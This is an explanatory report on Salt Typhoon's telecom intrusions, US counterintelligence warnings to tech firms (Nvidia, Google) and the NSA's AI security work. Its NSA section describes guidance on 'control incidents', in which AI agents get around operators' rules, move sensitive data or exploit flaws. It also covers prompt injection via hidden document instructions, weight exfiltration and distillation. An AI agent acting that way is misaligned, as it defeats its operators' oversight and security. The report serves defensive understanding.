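| US telecom companies hacked | At least 8 | December 4, 2024 | Axios |
| US telecom companies hacked | 9 | December 27, 2024 | Fortune |
| US companies hacked, all industries | At least 200 | August 27, 2025 | Whittaker |
| Countries affected | "Dozens" | December 4, 2024 | Axios |
| Countries affected | About 80 | August 27, 2025 | Defense One |
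| Organizations notified | Hundreds | December 2024 | Nextgov/FCW |
| Organizations notified | At least 600 | August 27, 2025 | Defense One |

The FBI told the 600 organizations that the hackers were interested in their systems, not that the hackers had entered all of them, so 600 isn't a count of victims. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) cites a November 2024 Politico report that the campaign had probably affected up to 80 telecom and internet companies. That estimate is unrelated to the 80 countries.

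### Did the government see it coming?

Several former officials told CyberScoop that the government had suffered a "failure of imagination". One said that telecom, finance and energy companies had a reputation for good security, so officials worried more about sectors such as health care and education. If intelligence agencies didn't anticipate the Salt Typhoon campaign, they had no specific warning to give. The public doesn't know whether the NSA intercepted anything about it beforehand.

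But the general danger was public by June 2022, when the NSA, CISA and the FBI published an advisory about Chinese government hackers exploiting network providers. Telecom executives also attended the secret White House briefing in the fall of 2023, according to KSL's *Chinese hack of US telecoms compromised more firms than previously known*. That warning concerned sabotage, not the possibility that spies were copying customers' call records, but it was still a good reason for the executives to have their networks searched.

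Jamil Jaffer, a former member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, told CyberScoop that the government "had that information and didn't know what to do with it". He said CISA's sighting of Salt Typhoon on federal networks should have led to a more aggressive hunt alongside companies. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who led a House cybersecurity panel, also complained that the information Congress received was "not timely".

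CISA replies that what it saw was unrelated to the attacks on carriers, although the same hackers were responsible. That defense is fair if the agency had only a few traces from one government network, but much weaker if the seized server had shown months earlier that the hackers were also inside phone companies. There is no way to tell which is closer to the truth without the dates and contents of the evidence.

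In June 2022, a report commissioned by CISA concluded that American phone networks had "major structural vulnerabilities" that foreign spies could exploit. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes how the agency resisted pressure from Congress and kept the report from the public for four years. The privacy group EPIC obtained it through a lawsuit and published it in November 2026.

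Senator Ron Wyden says that publishing the report earlier would have given Congress time to require better security and prevent the hacks. This probably overstates what the report could have done. The report deals with weaknesses in SS7 and Diameter, the systems phone networks use to exchange information. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers didn't get into American networks through SS7, though one said they had used it for some early reconnaissance. Congress might have responded with broad security standards that also covered routers, but it would have had to pass them, and carriers would have had to comply, within about two years.

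### Old flaws and missing logins

The hackers probably got in through known weaknesses that carriers hadn't fixed. The agencies reported in December 2024 that they had seen "no novel activity", and in August 2025 they still hadn't found the hackers using a flaw unknown to the product's maker. The flaws they listed as exploited include one from 2018 in Smart Install, a Cisco feature for setting up equipment remotely. In July 2019, the NSA had published a notice about misuse of Smart Install.

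In the days before a White House meeting with telecom executives on November 22, 2024, officials said that parts of the carriers' systems lacked a second login step, according to West Hawaii Today's *Emerging details of Chinese hack leave US officials increasingly concerned*. They also accused the companies of updating important parts of their networks too slowly. The officials had a reason to shift blame away from the government, but the technical evidence mostly supports them.

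A former official told CyberScoop that CISA's earlier warnings about the flaws were too vague and not aimed at telecom companies. But Laura Galante, who ran ODNI's cyber threat center until 2025, says that advisories named products that phone companies commonly used and hackers frequently broke into, and that agencies also shared intelligence with smaller groups. Both accounts could be true, because an advisory can name a router without telling phone companies that Chinese spies are currently breaking into that model in their industry. When the NSA warned military cargo carriers that hackers were trying to exploit flaws in their software, the carriers patched within hours, according to the NSA. Phone companies run far more equipment, some of it hard to update without interrupting service, but a warning that direct might have led them to give the work higher priority.

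Unpatched routers also don't explain why the hackers stayed hidden for so long. According to CISA (2025), the large routers they targeted are difficult to monitor, and defenders often have little information about what is happening on them. The hackers made monitoring harder by altering the routers' settings and software, and could set up hidden tunnels that made their activity appear in the logs as coming from inside the network. Patching the listed flaws might not have kept them out everywhere, because even in August 2025 the agencies described the hackers' first point of entry as a "critical information gap".

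### The carriers' account

The carriers' main complaint about the response is that too many agencies contacted them, after the government had earlier told them too little. A telecom industry source told CyberScoop that officials "behaved like 'puppies piling on'". Staff who should have been removing the hackers spent their time on phone calls, some with agencies that had no role in the case. When a company briefed one agency, another would complain that it hadn't received the same briefing. CISA's official said the agencies had tried to coordinate their calls but hadn't done it perfectly. Giving each company a single government contact would have been a simple improvement.

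People close to the telecom industry disagree about whether its relationship with CISA was already in trouble. One former official said it had "degraded over the last eight years", partly because CISA is responsible for eight of the 16 infrastructure sectors and treats telecom like all the others. Dave DeWalt, a venture capitalist on the committee of industry executives that advises the White House on telecom security, said cooperation with CISA had been good and had improved under President Biden.

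In late December 2024, AT&T and Verizon said their networks were secure after the intrusions. Verizon said the hackers had targeted a small number of prominent customers in government and politics, and that it had notified those customers, according to To Vima. AT&T said it was still monitoring and repairing its networks, Fortune (2024) reported.

T-Mobile's engineers noticed unauthorized users running commands on routers to learn the network's layout. Jeff Simon, then the company's security chief, told Bloomberg News that the commands weren't "inherently malicious" but included some already linked to Salt Typhoon. The engineers shut the intruders out before they reached customer data, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

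Simon and three colleagues also went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). OODA Loop's *T-Mobile Cyber Staff Chopped Cable After Finding Chinese Hack* dates the visit to a night in November 2024, shortly after news of the attacks on other carriers. In Simon's *An Update on Recent Cyberattacks Targeting the US Wireless Companies*, T-Mobile denies that the hackers had long-term access to its customers' calls and messages.

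T-Mobile's engineers found the hackers themselves, but they presumably learned from someone outside the company which commands to associate with Salt Typhoon. Simon doesn't appear to have said whether the source was an agency, Microsoft or another carrier. The specific technical details seem to have helped because T-Mobile was watching its routers closely enough to use them. A general warning might have accomplished much less, since the company's chief executive at first doubted that the hackers were in its network.

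According to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026), Machtinger said in February 2026 that the companies most successful at limiting the damage were those that engaged early with the FBI and CISA after the campaign became public. This is plausible, but the FBI has an interest in encouraging companies to call it. Companies that call early may also have better security teams, which would help them recover with or without the FBI.

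### Unfinished inquiries and withdrawn rules

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which had examined the Log4j flaw and the Exchange Online breach, had barely begun a delayed investigation of Salt Typhoon when the Trump administration removed all its members in January 2025. Jaffer said he would have pressed the board to examine what the government knew and when, which is the main open question about the warnings. The board was well placed to answer it because it had already compared companies' accounts with classified information in its Log4j review. The House Homeland Security Committee opened an inquiry that includes how well agencies shared information.

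The carriers have withheld evidence too. In February 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, said that Verizon and AT&T were preventing the release of security assessments she wanted to see that were connected with the intrusions. The companies may reasonably fear that the assessments would help hackers or people suing them. But without the assessments, Congress has to rely on the carriers' word that they have fixed the problems.

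The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, tried to impose stronger requirements. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, it ruled that the wiretap law already required carriers to protect their networks from unlawful access. It also proposed that carriers certify every year that they had a plan for managing cyber risks. On November 20, 2025, the commission, now under Republican control, voted 2 to 1 to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, argued that the ruling had misread the law and that carriers had already agreed to improve their security voluntarily.

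Neuberger had argued for mandatory rules, citing British officials who believed that Britain's rules would have helped it find and contain the hackers faster. But those officials were judging their own rules, and Salt Typhoon reportedly targeted the phone calls of senior officials in Downing Street. A former US official also told CyberScoop that companies in heavily regulated industries still suffer break-ins. Rules can still be worthwhile without stopping every intrusion. Requiring a second login step on important equipment, for example, would have addressed one of the weaknesses officials found.

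Congress is now considering a voluntary approach. *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) describes a September 2026 bill from Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz that would have carriers, suppliers and agencies write a set of best practices within 18 months of its passage. Companies could choose to have independent assessors certify that they follow the practices. Cruz argues that federal mandates quickly become outdated. That is a real risk, but the NSA's Smart Install notice was also voluntary, and carriers had years to act on it. Certification might do more than the notice did, because large customers could refuse to buy from a carrier without it.

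### Have the carriers removed the hackers?

In May 2025, Leatherman said the hackers were "largely contained" but the FBI was waiting for the carriers to confirm whether the hackers had been completely removed. Containment means the hackers can't do much for now, but removal is harder to prove because they may have created other ways in before the carriers closed the original one. Each carrier investigates its own network, so the FBI relies partly on the judgment of companies that didn't notice the hackers the first time.

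Nobody had confirmed that the hackers were fully removed by February 2026, when Machtinger called the threat "still very, very much ongoing". Federal officials were still giving similar warnings that September, according to Starks. In August, a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecom companies still had equipment, data center space or network connections in the United States despite earlier crackdowns. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. That doesn't prove the company helped the hackers, since internet traffic often crosses networks without their owners' knowledge, but it gives American carriers another set of connections to check.

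## Are technology companies warned about spies who target their people?

Foreign intelligence services target people at technology companies by bribing an engineer, befriending an executive or inviting a researcher to give a well-paid talk abroad. US agencies sometimes warn the target in a defensive briefing, but they have wide discretion over whether to give one. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, testified in December 2026 that he had never received such a briefing about a business contact whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence.

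### Who gives defensive briefings?

The FBI leads counterintelligence investigations inside the United States, so any warning to a company usually comes from an agent at its local field office. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, mostly addresses whole industries. In 2021, it chose five technologies to focus its outreach on, including AI and semiconductors. It can explain how spies operate, but it doesn't investigate individual suspects. Military investigators, such as the Air Force Office of Special Investigations, brief companies whose technology matters to the armed forces.

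Some briefings are general. An agent might visit Halden Optics, the invented parts maker, and describe how spies pose as recruiters. A Halden researcher might hear this without connecting it to a friendly recruiter who has been writing to them. Other briefings follow from evidence about one person. If an intercepted message shows that the recruiter works for a foreign service, an agent could tell the researcher who the recruiter is, ask what the two have discussed, and advise leaving the work laptop at home on the next trip abroad.

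No public rule appears to specify when an agency must give a company this second kind of briefing. The intelligence agencies' duty to warn doesn't cover recruitment or theft. Politicians have somewhat more protection. In August 2020, Attorney General William Barr ordered the FBI to consider a defensive briefing before seeking foreign intelligence surveillance of a federal official or candidate, and to record its reasons if it decided against one.

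### Why an investigation can mean silence

A warning can ruin an investigation. If the Halden researcher suddenly stops replying, the recruiter may guess why and leave the country. The researcher might also tell the recruiter about the FBI's visit, and agents may not yet know whether the researcher is a target or an accomplice.

The FBI faced this problem in 2016, when it considered warning Donald Trump's presidential campaign about Russian interference. According to a 2019 report by the Justice Department's inspector general, the FBI's head of counterintelligence decided against a briefing. He reasoned that if anyone in the campaign was working with the Russians, a warning would give that person a chance to cover it up.

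In other cases, agents have warned someone while still investigating. Axios reported in 2020 that the FBI had briefed Eric Swalwell, then a California congressman, around 2015 about a suspected Chinese operative who had helped raise money for his campaign. Swalwell cut off contact, and officials didn't accuse him of wrongdoing. The suspect left the United States in 2015, before the investigation was finished. No public evidence shows that the briefing prompted her departure, but the risk of losing a suspect this way makes investigators hesitate to warn targets.

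A company can sometimes help catch the spy. After a Chinese intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, began cultivating an engineer at GE Aviation, the company and the engineer worked with the FBI to lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him in 2018. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. This approach requires US agents to trust the company, which is harder when the person they might need to warn runs the company.

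### What was Nvidia told?

The Nvidia case concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore data center company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has acknowledged a personal relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who isn't related to him. US intelligence officials have raised concerns that China's main civilian intelligence agency recruited her, according to New York Times reporting summarized by Cameron (2026) in *What did Trump admin know about Nvidia spy claims*. Revell (2026) reported in *Suspected Chinese intelligence asset gained access to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that she allegedly met him several times while she was under US surveillance.

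The allegation is unproven, and prosecutors don't appear to have charged her with anything. Huang says in his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he never gave her sensitive information and didn't believe she was a spy. Nvidia's board began examining whether the relationship had compromised company secrets, according to *Silicon Valley is 'a center for espionage,' former FBI agent warns* (Revell, 2026). The board doesn't appear to have published its findings.

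Press reports and a government timeline cited by Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, suggest how much officials knew before the public did:

| Date | Reported event | What it told Nvidia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Commerce Department investigators ask Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records | Investigators were interested in Megaspeed | Gioino |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its block list | Nothing new | Gioino |
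| About November 2025 | Officials brief President Trump on the relationship | No reported warning | Cameron |
| May 2026 | A classified memo goes to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick before Trump's visit to China | No reported warning | Cameron |
| May 2026 | Culper Research, an investment firm, publicly calls the relationship "uncomfortably close" | An outsider saw a risk | Cameron |
| October 29, 2026 | News organizations report the suspicion of spying | US officials suspected a spy | Revell |

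The accounts of the presidential briefing and the memo rely heavily on anonymous sources, and Trump disputes part of them. When asked whether he had known of the allegations before or during the China trip, which Huang joined, he said he "didn't hear about it then". Culper also had a motive to alarm investors, because it bets on share prices falling.

Huang told the Senate, "I never received a defensive intelligence briefing about her." He had said the same in a closed interview with two House committees two days earlier, according to AP's *Huang tells House panels he did not believe woman was a spy* (2026). He maintains that he learned of the suspicion from the Times, according to Tangermann's *FBI Opens Criminal Investigation Into Nvidia* (2026). No agency appears to have contradicted him. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has asked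 why the administration "did not tell Nvidia about its national security concerns".

The public evidence therefore suggests that nobody warned Huang, but his denial covers only briefings he received about one person. He testified that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for dealing with government bodies, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by its Republican majority. An agency could have told Teter or someone else at the company something that never reached Huang.

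Nvidia says it received no formal warning about Megaspeed either. The Commerce Department can put a company on its Entity List, which restricts exports to that company, or send the seller an "is informed" letter requiring a license for sales to a particular customer. An Nvidia spokesperson said the government had done neither and that the June 2025 block was voluntary. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, has asked the department for a list of all such letters since January 2025, which should show whether Nvidia is right.

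The request for sales records may have worked as an accidental warning, since Nvidia put Megaspeed on its block list a month later, but it would have given Huang no reason to suspect a spy. Huang told the House committees that he didn't know or recall why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Tangermann reports that Nvidia kept selling chips to Megaspeed after the block, and that lawmakers are asking why. Huang also testified that he had stayed in "sporadic" contact with the Megaspeed executive until a few months before the interview, so a briefing in late 2025, when officials had reportedly told Trump, could still have changed what he did.

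According to the committee's summary, Huang said he was unaware of the FBI's public warnings about Chinese spying. The summary comes from lawmakers who are highly critical of him, but he also admitted in his own statement that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". Nvidia is easily large enough for the FBI's council of big companies, but a bulletin sent to a company's security department won't help its chief executive if he never hears about it.

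### Did officials have a good reason to stay silent?

The government doesn't appear to have explained why it gave no briefing. Officials may have wanted to protect the surveillance, or feared that Huang would tell his contact about it. They were also investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, and Nvidia's records were evidence. According to a CBS News report relayed by Tangermann, the FBI is now investigating whether the Megaspeed executive broke the law that requires foreign agents to register. (Tangermann's headline wrongly makes Nvidia the subject of that investigation.)

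These are serious reasons, but an agent could have given Huang a useful warning without revealing the surveillance. The agent could have told him that Chinese intelligence was interested in people around him, and that he should keep his devices with him when he traveled. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) says his testimony showed she "could have had access to his devices while in China". Huang also said he had held a security clearance at various times but didn't recall whether he still had one. If he did, agents might have been able to tell him more.

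In *I'm a counterintelligence expert, and I'm wondering why the FBI and CIA* (2026), Jan Goldman, who teaches at The Citadel, a military college, asks why the FBI and CIA didn't step in and why Congress isn't investigating that failure. Frank Figliuzzi, a former head of FBI counterintelligence, mainly blames Trump for reportedly knowing and doing nothing (*The Nvidia Honeypot*, 2026). His criticism depends on the disputed reports of the briefing, and the FBI wouldn't normally need a president's permission to warn an executive. Congress may still investigate. At the Senate hearing, Scott promised to find out "who knew what and when they knew it" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

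If agents didn't want to approach Huang, they could have spoken to Nvidia's board, as the administration later offered to do. Huang resigned in mid-November, and Nvidia reinstated him that month after Trump said US officials believed he posed no security risk. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance offered during Huang's absence to have officials reassure the board about his return. There are no reports of a similar offer to warn the board before the allegations became public.

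Nvidia has since made itself easier to warn. It has created a vice president of global intelligence, a chief compliance officer and a board committee on national security and export controls. Its chief security officer will report directly to Huang. That should get ordinary warnings to Huang faster, but a warning about Huang himself would be better sent to the board committee than to someone who reports to him.

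### Google found its own thief

Google was the first to notice the theft by Linwei Ding, one of its software engineers. According to the indictment, Ding began copying confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centers in May 2022, and took more than 1,000 files. He pasted the material into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid detection. By May 2023, he had founded an AI company in China while still working for Google.

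Google detected further uploads in December 2023 and questioned Ding. He assured an investigator that he had deleted the files and wasn't planning to leave. Later that month, he resigned, and Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his Chinese company. Google then searched his network activity and found the earlier uploads. It also found that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door so that he would appear to be at work while he was in China.

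The FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, 2024, about a week after Google learned of the Beijing presentation, and arrested him that March. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors don't have to show that a spy agency recruited the thief, so the verdict doesn't mean that one recruited Ding.

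The response was fast once Google understood what it had found, but Google didn't reach that point until about 19 months after the first theft. The indictment doesn't mention any earlier government warning. An agency might have had little to offer, because most of the evidence was in Google's own logs. The best outside clue was Ding's Chinese company, which he was promoting to investors. Someone checking whether the founders of new Chinese AI companies also worked for American companies might have spotted him months earlier, using only public information.

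At Nvidia, the government reportedly had the important evidence, little of which the company could have found in its own records. A company therefore can't rely on monitoring its staff to catch an outsider who befriends an executive. However, government agencies can't see an employee copying files at a desk.

### Is the help one-sided?

Some technology executives complain that the government's help against spies is often one-sided, while military investigators say they are helping companies protect themselves (DiMolfetta, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*, 2026). Both can be right. An investigator who asks a company about a suspicious employee may prevent a theft, but the company may hear nothing more for years because the case is secret. Its security staff then can't tell whether to watch the employee's colleagues or whether their report was useful.

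Agents could reduce this frustration without discussing the evidence. They could tell the company whether to keep an employee's access unchanged, give it a date for the next conversation, and say when the case has closed. But keeping in touch takes agents' time, and the FBI doesn't appear to publish how many agents work on its counterintelligence squads. According to figures Senator Mark Warner obtained in 2025, nearly a quarter of all FBI agents were working on immigration enforcement. Some had presumably come from counterintelligence, which would leave fewer people to brief companies, but the published totals don't show how many.

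## What does the NSA's AI security center do for AI companies?

The NSA founded its AI Security Center in 2023 after one of its own studies identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security problem. The center publishes security advice, and officials say it also shares intelligence privately with a few leading AI companies. Outsiders have almost no evidence about that intelligence.

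### Whom the center serves

General Paul Nakasone announced the center at the National Press Club in Washington on September 28, 2023, shortly before he retired as the NSA's director. Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) reported his warning that the American lead in AI "should not be taken for granted". Schneier's *NSA AI Security Center* quotes the Associated Press on the study that preceded the center. The center would combine AI security work from across the agency, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. Nakasone also wanted it to be the "focal point" for applying foreign intelligence to AI security (The Record's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*). He joined OpenAI's board the following year.

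Because the AI security center was set up inside the Collaboration Center, it started with analysts who were used to talking to technology companies and with existing agreements with those companies. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the center's web page, lists three tasks: countering weaknesses in AI systems, building partnerships with industry and other experts, and promoting good security practices. The page defines AI security as keeping systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". For example, a model could learn the wrong thing if someone slipped false information into its training data, or reveal the wrong thing if a user tricked it into disclosing a secret.

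According to the same page, the center's purpose is to promote secure AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base. It therefore deals with AI companies largely because the military and its suppliers use their products. This focus makes little difference to a large AI company with government customers, but a start-up with valuable research and no government business has a weaker claim on the center's time, even if foreign spies are just as interested in the start-up.

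In autumn 2026, the center became the Super Intelligence Security Center after President Trump began trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", a term that already had a technical meaning (Croxton, *'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Only the name seems to have changed, since the center's tasks still closely match those Nakasone announced. Its web page now credits the NSA with "decades-long SI expertise" and still places the center inside the Collaboration Center, though the NSA's reorganization could move it.

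### Advice for users, then for developers

In April 2024, the center published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). NSA (2024) wrote it for organizations that run AI systems built by someone else. That includes a defense contractor installing a chatbot, but not the company that made it.

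The NSA, CISA, the FBI and foreign partners then issued guidance on AI data, which the law firm Alston & Bird summarizes in *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025). The guidance covers unreliable data suppliers, deliberate tampering and "data drift", in which the data a system receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data, even without an attacker. In December 2025, the NSA added guidance on using AI in operational technology, the equipment that runs factories and utilities.

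The October 2026 guidance is much more relevant to frontier AI companies. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents, which are systems that can act by themselves. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is part of the Commerce Department.) It covers "control incidents", in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and gets around its operator's rules or security measures. Examples include an agent moving sensitive data to an unauthorized system or exploiting a flaw to gain access it shouldn't have (NSA, 2026).

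The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices, including giving each agent access only to the information and tools its task requires, sending its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and being able to stop it quickly. It also advises companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit security mistakes.

The practices don't focus on foreign spies, however. If a hacker hides instructions in a document and an agent follows them, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the agent's actions as instructed, so they don't consider the hacker's trick the primary cause of a control incident. Some of the practices would still hinder spies. For example, the agencies tell companies to pay particular attention to ways an agent could copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. A human intruder would want to use the same routes, because anyone with the weights can run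 the model without its owner's permission.

The ninth practice is to notify the government about incidents. Unlike a warning, a notification goes from the company to the government, but the agency that receives it could use it to warn other companies.

AI companies also have ordinary office networks, so they can use the NSA's general advisories about hackers. In October 2026, the NSA published one about hackers linked to the Chinese government who combine automated and hands-on tools to steal sensitive data. An AI company could search its systems for signs of these methods, though thousands of other organizations received the advisory at the same time.

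### Private exchange with a few companies

The best public description of the center's private work comes from a September 2024 interview with Kristina Walter, who had taken over the Collaboration Center that June. Walter told The Washington Times that the NSA was forming a few partnerships with "big frontier companies" and favored "quality over quantity". She wouldn't name the companies, but said the NSA was choosing those with the greatest effect on national security.

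Walter wanted to share what the NSA knew about foreign governments attacking AI and misusing it. If the NSA told an AI company that hackers had stolen an engineer's password, the company could reset it and check what the hackers had opened. If the NSA also told the company that these hackers were using its chatbot to write malicious software, the company could close their accounts and look for similar ones. A tip about misuse protects the hackers' other targets more than it protects the AI company.

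Dealing with so few companies is a big advantage. The Collaboration Center can't speak to all 300,000 defense contractors, but a few analysts could easily know the security chief of every frontier AI company. They should then be able to reach the right person with a phone call, without the confusion that delayed Littleton's response to the FBI. The NSA would still need new information for the companies and permission to share it in time.

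Walter also tried to reassure companies that might be nervous about working with a spy agency. She said the Collaboration Center's partnerships played no part in American offensive hacking, and that foreign governments were targeting the companies "whether they're working with us or not". She added that her team had not dealt with Nakasone "in his capacity on the board" of OpenAI.

The interview is evidence of what the NSA planned in 2024, when it was still choosing partners. Walter expected to publish advisories jointly with AI companies, but the two 2026 publications most relevant to those companies, on control incidents and on Chinese distillation, name only government agencies as authors. AI companies may have contributed to either without being named.

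### Testing a model and warning its maker

AI companies have a different government contact for testing their models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which joined OpenAI and Anthropic to make five companies. It also renegotiated its earlier partnerships. By then, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI has since been given a "super intelligence" name too.

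Companies often remove some or all of the safeguards from the models they give CAISI. Testers can then see what a model could do for someone who had disabled its safeguards, such as a spy who had stolen the weights. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

AI companies need warnings about other people's plans as well as tests of their own models. If testers find that a new model can break into poorly defended networks, its maker can strengthen the safeguards before releasing it, but still won't know whether anyone is trying to steal it. If the NSA intercepted a message about a plot to copy the model's weights on Friday, the company would need to hear about it before then, however the model had performed in the tests.

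Some tests uncover weaknesses that an attacker could use. In 2025, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that both companies then described improvements they had made as a result. This is better evidence of practical help than anything the AI Security Center has published, because the companies confirmed it. But the testers found the problems by examining the systems, so the case isn't evidence that either company received foreign intelligence.

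The NSA's role in testing grew in June 2026, when an executive order directed national security agencies to create classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. Under the order, companies can choose to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to qualify, after consulting CISA and other offices. The order forbids turning this arrangement into a compulsory licensing system.

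"We want access to all the models," Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at a conference on August 27, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Kosiba didn't name the companies the agency was talking to or say whether any had shared an unreleased model. It was unclear whether the 30-day program had started. The White House had said the program would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download.

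"Access" could mean that NSA staff use a model through the company's own service, run a copy on government computers, or have it probe classified networks for weaknesses. None of these requires the NSA to tell the company anything about spies. Regular contact over testing could still speed up a warning, because staff on both sides would know whom to call. But a 30-day window just before release is late for such a warning, since spies may have been interested in the model throughout its training.

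The NSA is also an Anthropic customer. It has been experimenting with the company's Mythos model to test the defenses of US military networks and look for weaknesses in foreign ones, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. According to a June headline in Small Wars Journal, the Financial Times reported that the agency had embedded Anthropic engineers to help with cyber operations. This gives the NSA a practical reason to keep foreign hackers away from Anthropic, even though the Pentagon has labeled the company a supply-chain risk. But much of the closest known contact between the two serves the NSA's needs, and protecting the company is at most a side benefit.

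### What did the distillation advisory add?

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI publicly accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it the government's most detailed public account of the practice.

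Distillation doesn't require a break-in, and it produces only an imitation, whereas a thief who copied the weights would have the model itself. Many uses of distillation are legitimate. Toner (2026) told senators that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, and that academics often distill companies' models in their research. The agencies object to companies that distill models on a huge scale, breaking the terms of use and getting around a ban on customers in China.

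American AI companies already knew much of this. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been victims of distillation attacks, according to Lawfare. OpenAI and Anthropic had named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax among the companies responsible (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a House committee in April that xAI had made similar accusations. Anthropic had also publicly accused Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

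| Subject | Already public | Added by the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Companies accused | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba | StepFun, Z.AI |
| Scale | 16 million exchanges with Claude; 100,000 queries in one attack on Gemini | Billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok |
| American models targeted | Mostly each company's account of its own | Combined lists for individual Chinese companies |
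| Beijing's role | Suspected | "Likely" aware |

The combined lists are probably the most useful addition, because Anthropic can see what a customer asks Claude but not what the same customer asks GPT-5. According to the advisory, Moonshot used 18 American models from four companies. The agencies found that Chinese companies' systems automatically switched to another route when an American company blocked one, so an AI company that believes it has stopped a campaign may only have pushed it to a reseller or a competitor.

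Some of the advisory's claims would be hard to establish from American companies' logs alone, such as which Chinese model a set of answers went into, or that the Chinese companies check the answers for signs of sabotage. Foreign intelligence may have supplied some of this. The agencies are more cautious about the Chinese government, which they say was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web points out that knowing about the campaigns doesn't mean directing them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes beyond the agencies' main wording when it describes Beijing as tacitly encouraging the practice. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

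The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025, after the stated period and too late to have helped train the original R1. DeepSeek kept updating its models, so the agencies may have meant later versions. The discrepancy doesn't disprove the main accusation, which several American companies had made independently, but engineers need the right months to search old logs for DeepSeek's activity.

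### What could companies do with it?

The first of the agencies' three recommendations was better detection. They told companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could produce, and other unusual patterns. A single account may not look suspicious, so the company has to notice when thousands of accounts behave alike. Anthropic's 16 million exchanges, for example, came from 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 each, which an enthusiastic customer could reach.

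Anthropic had evidently done that before February, so this advice was probably more useful to smaller AI companies and to the cloud providers and resellers that give customers access to several models. They may have carried some of the traffic without realizing what it was for.

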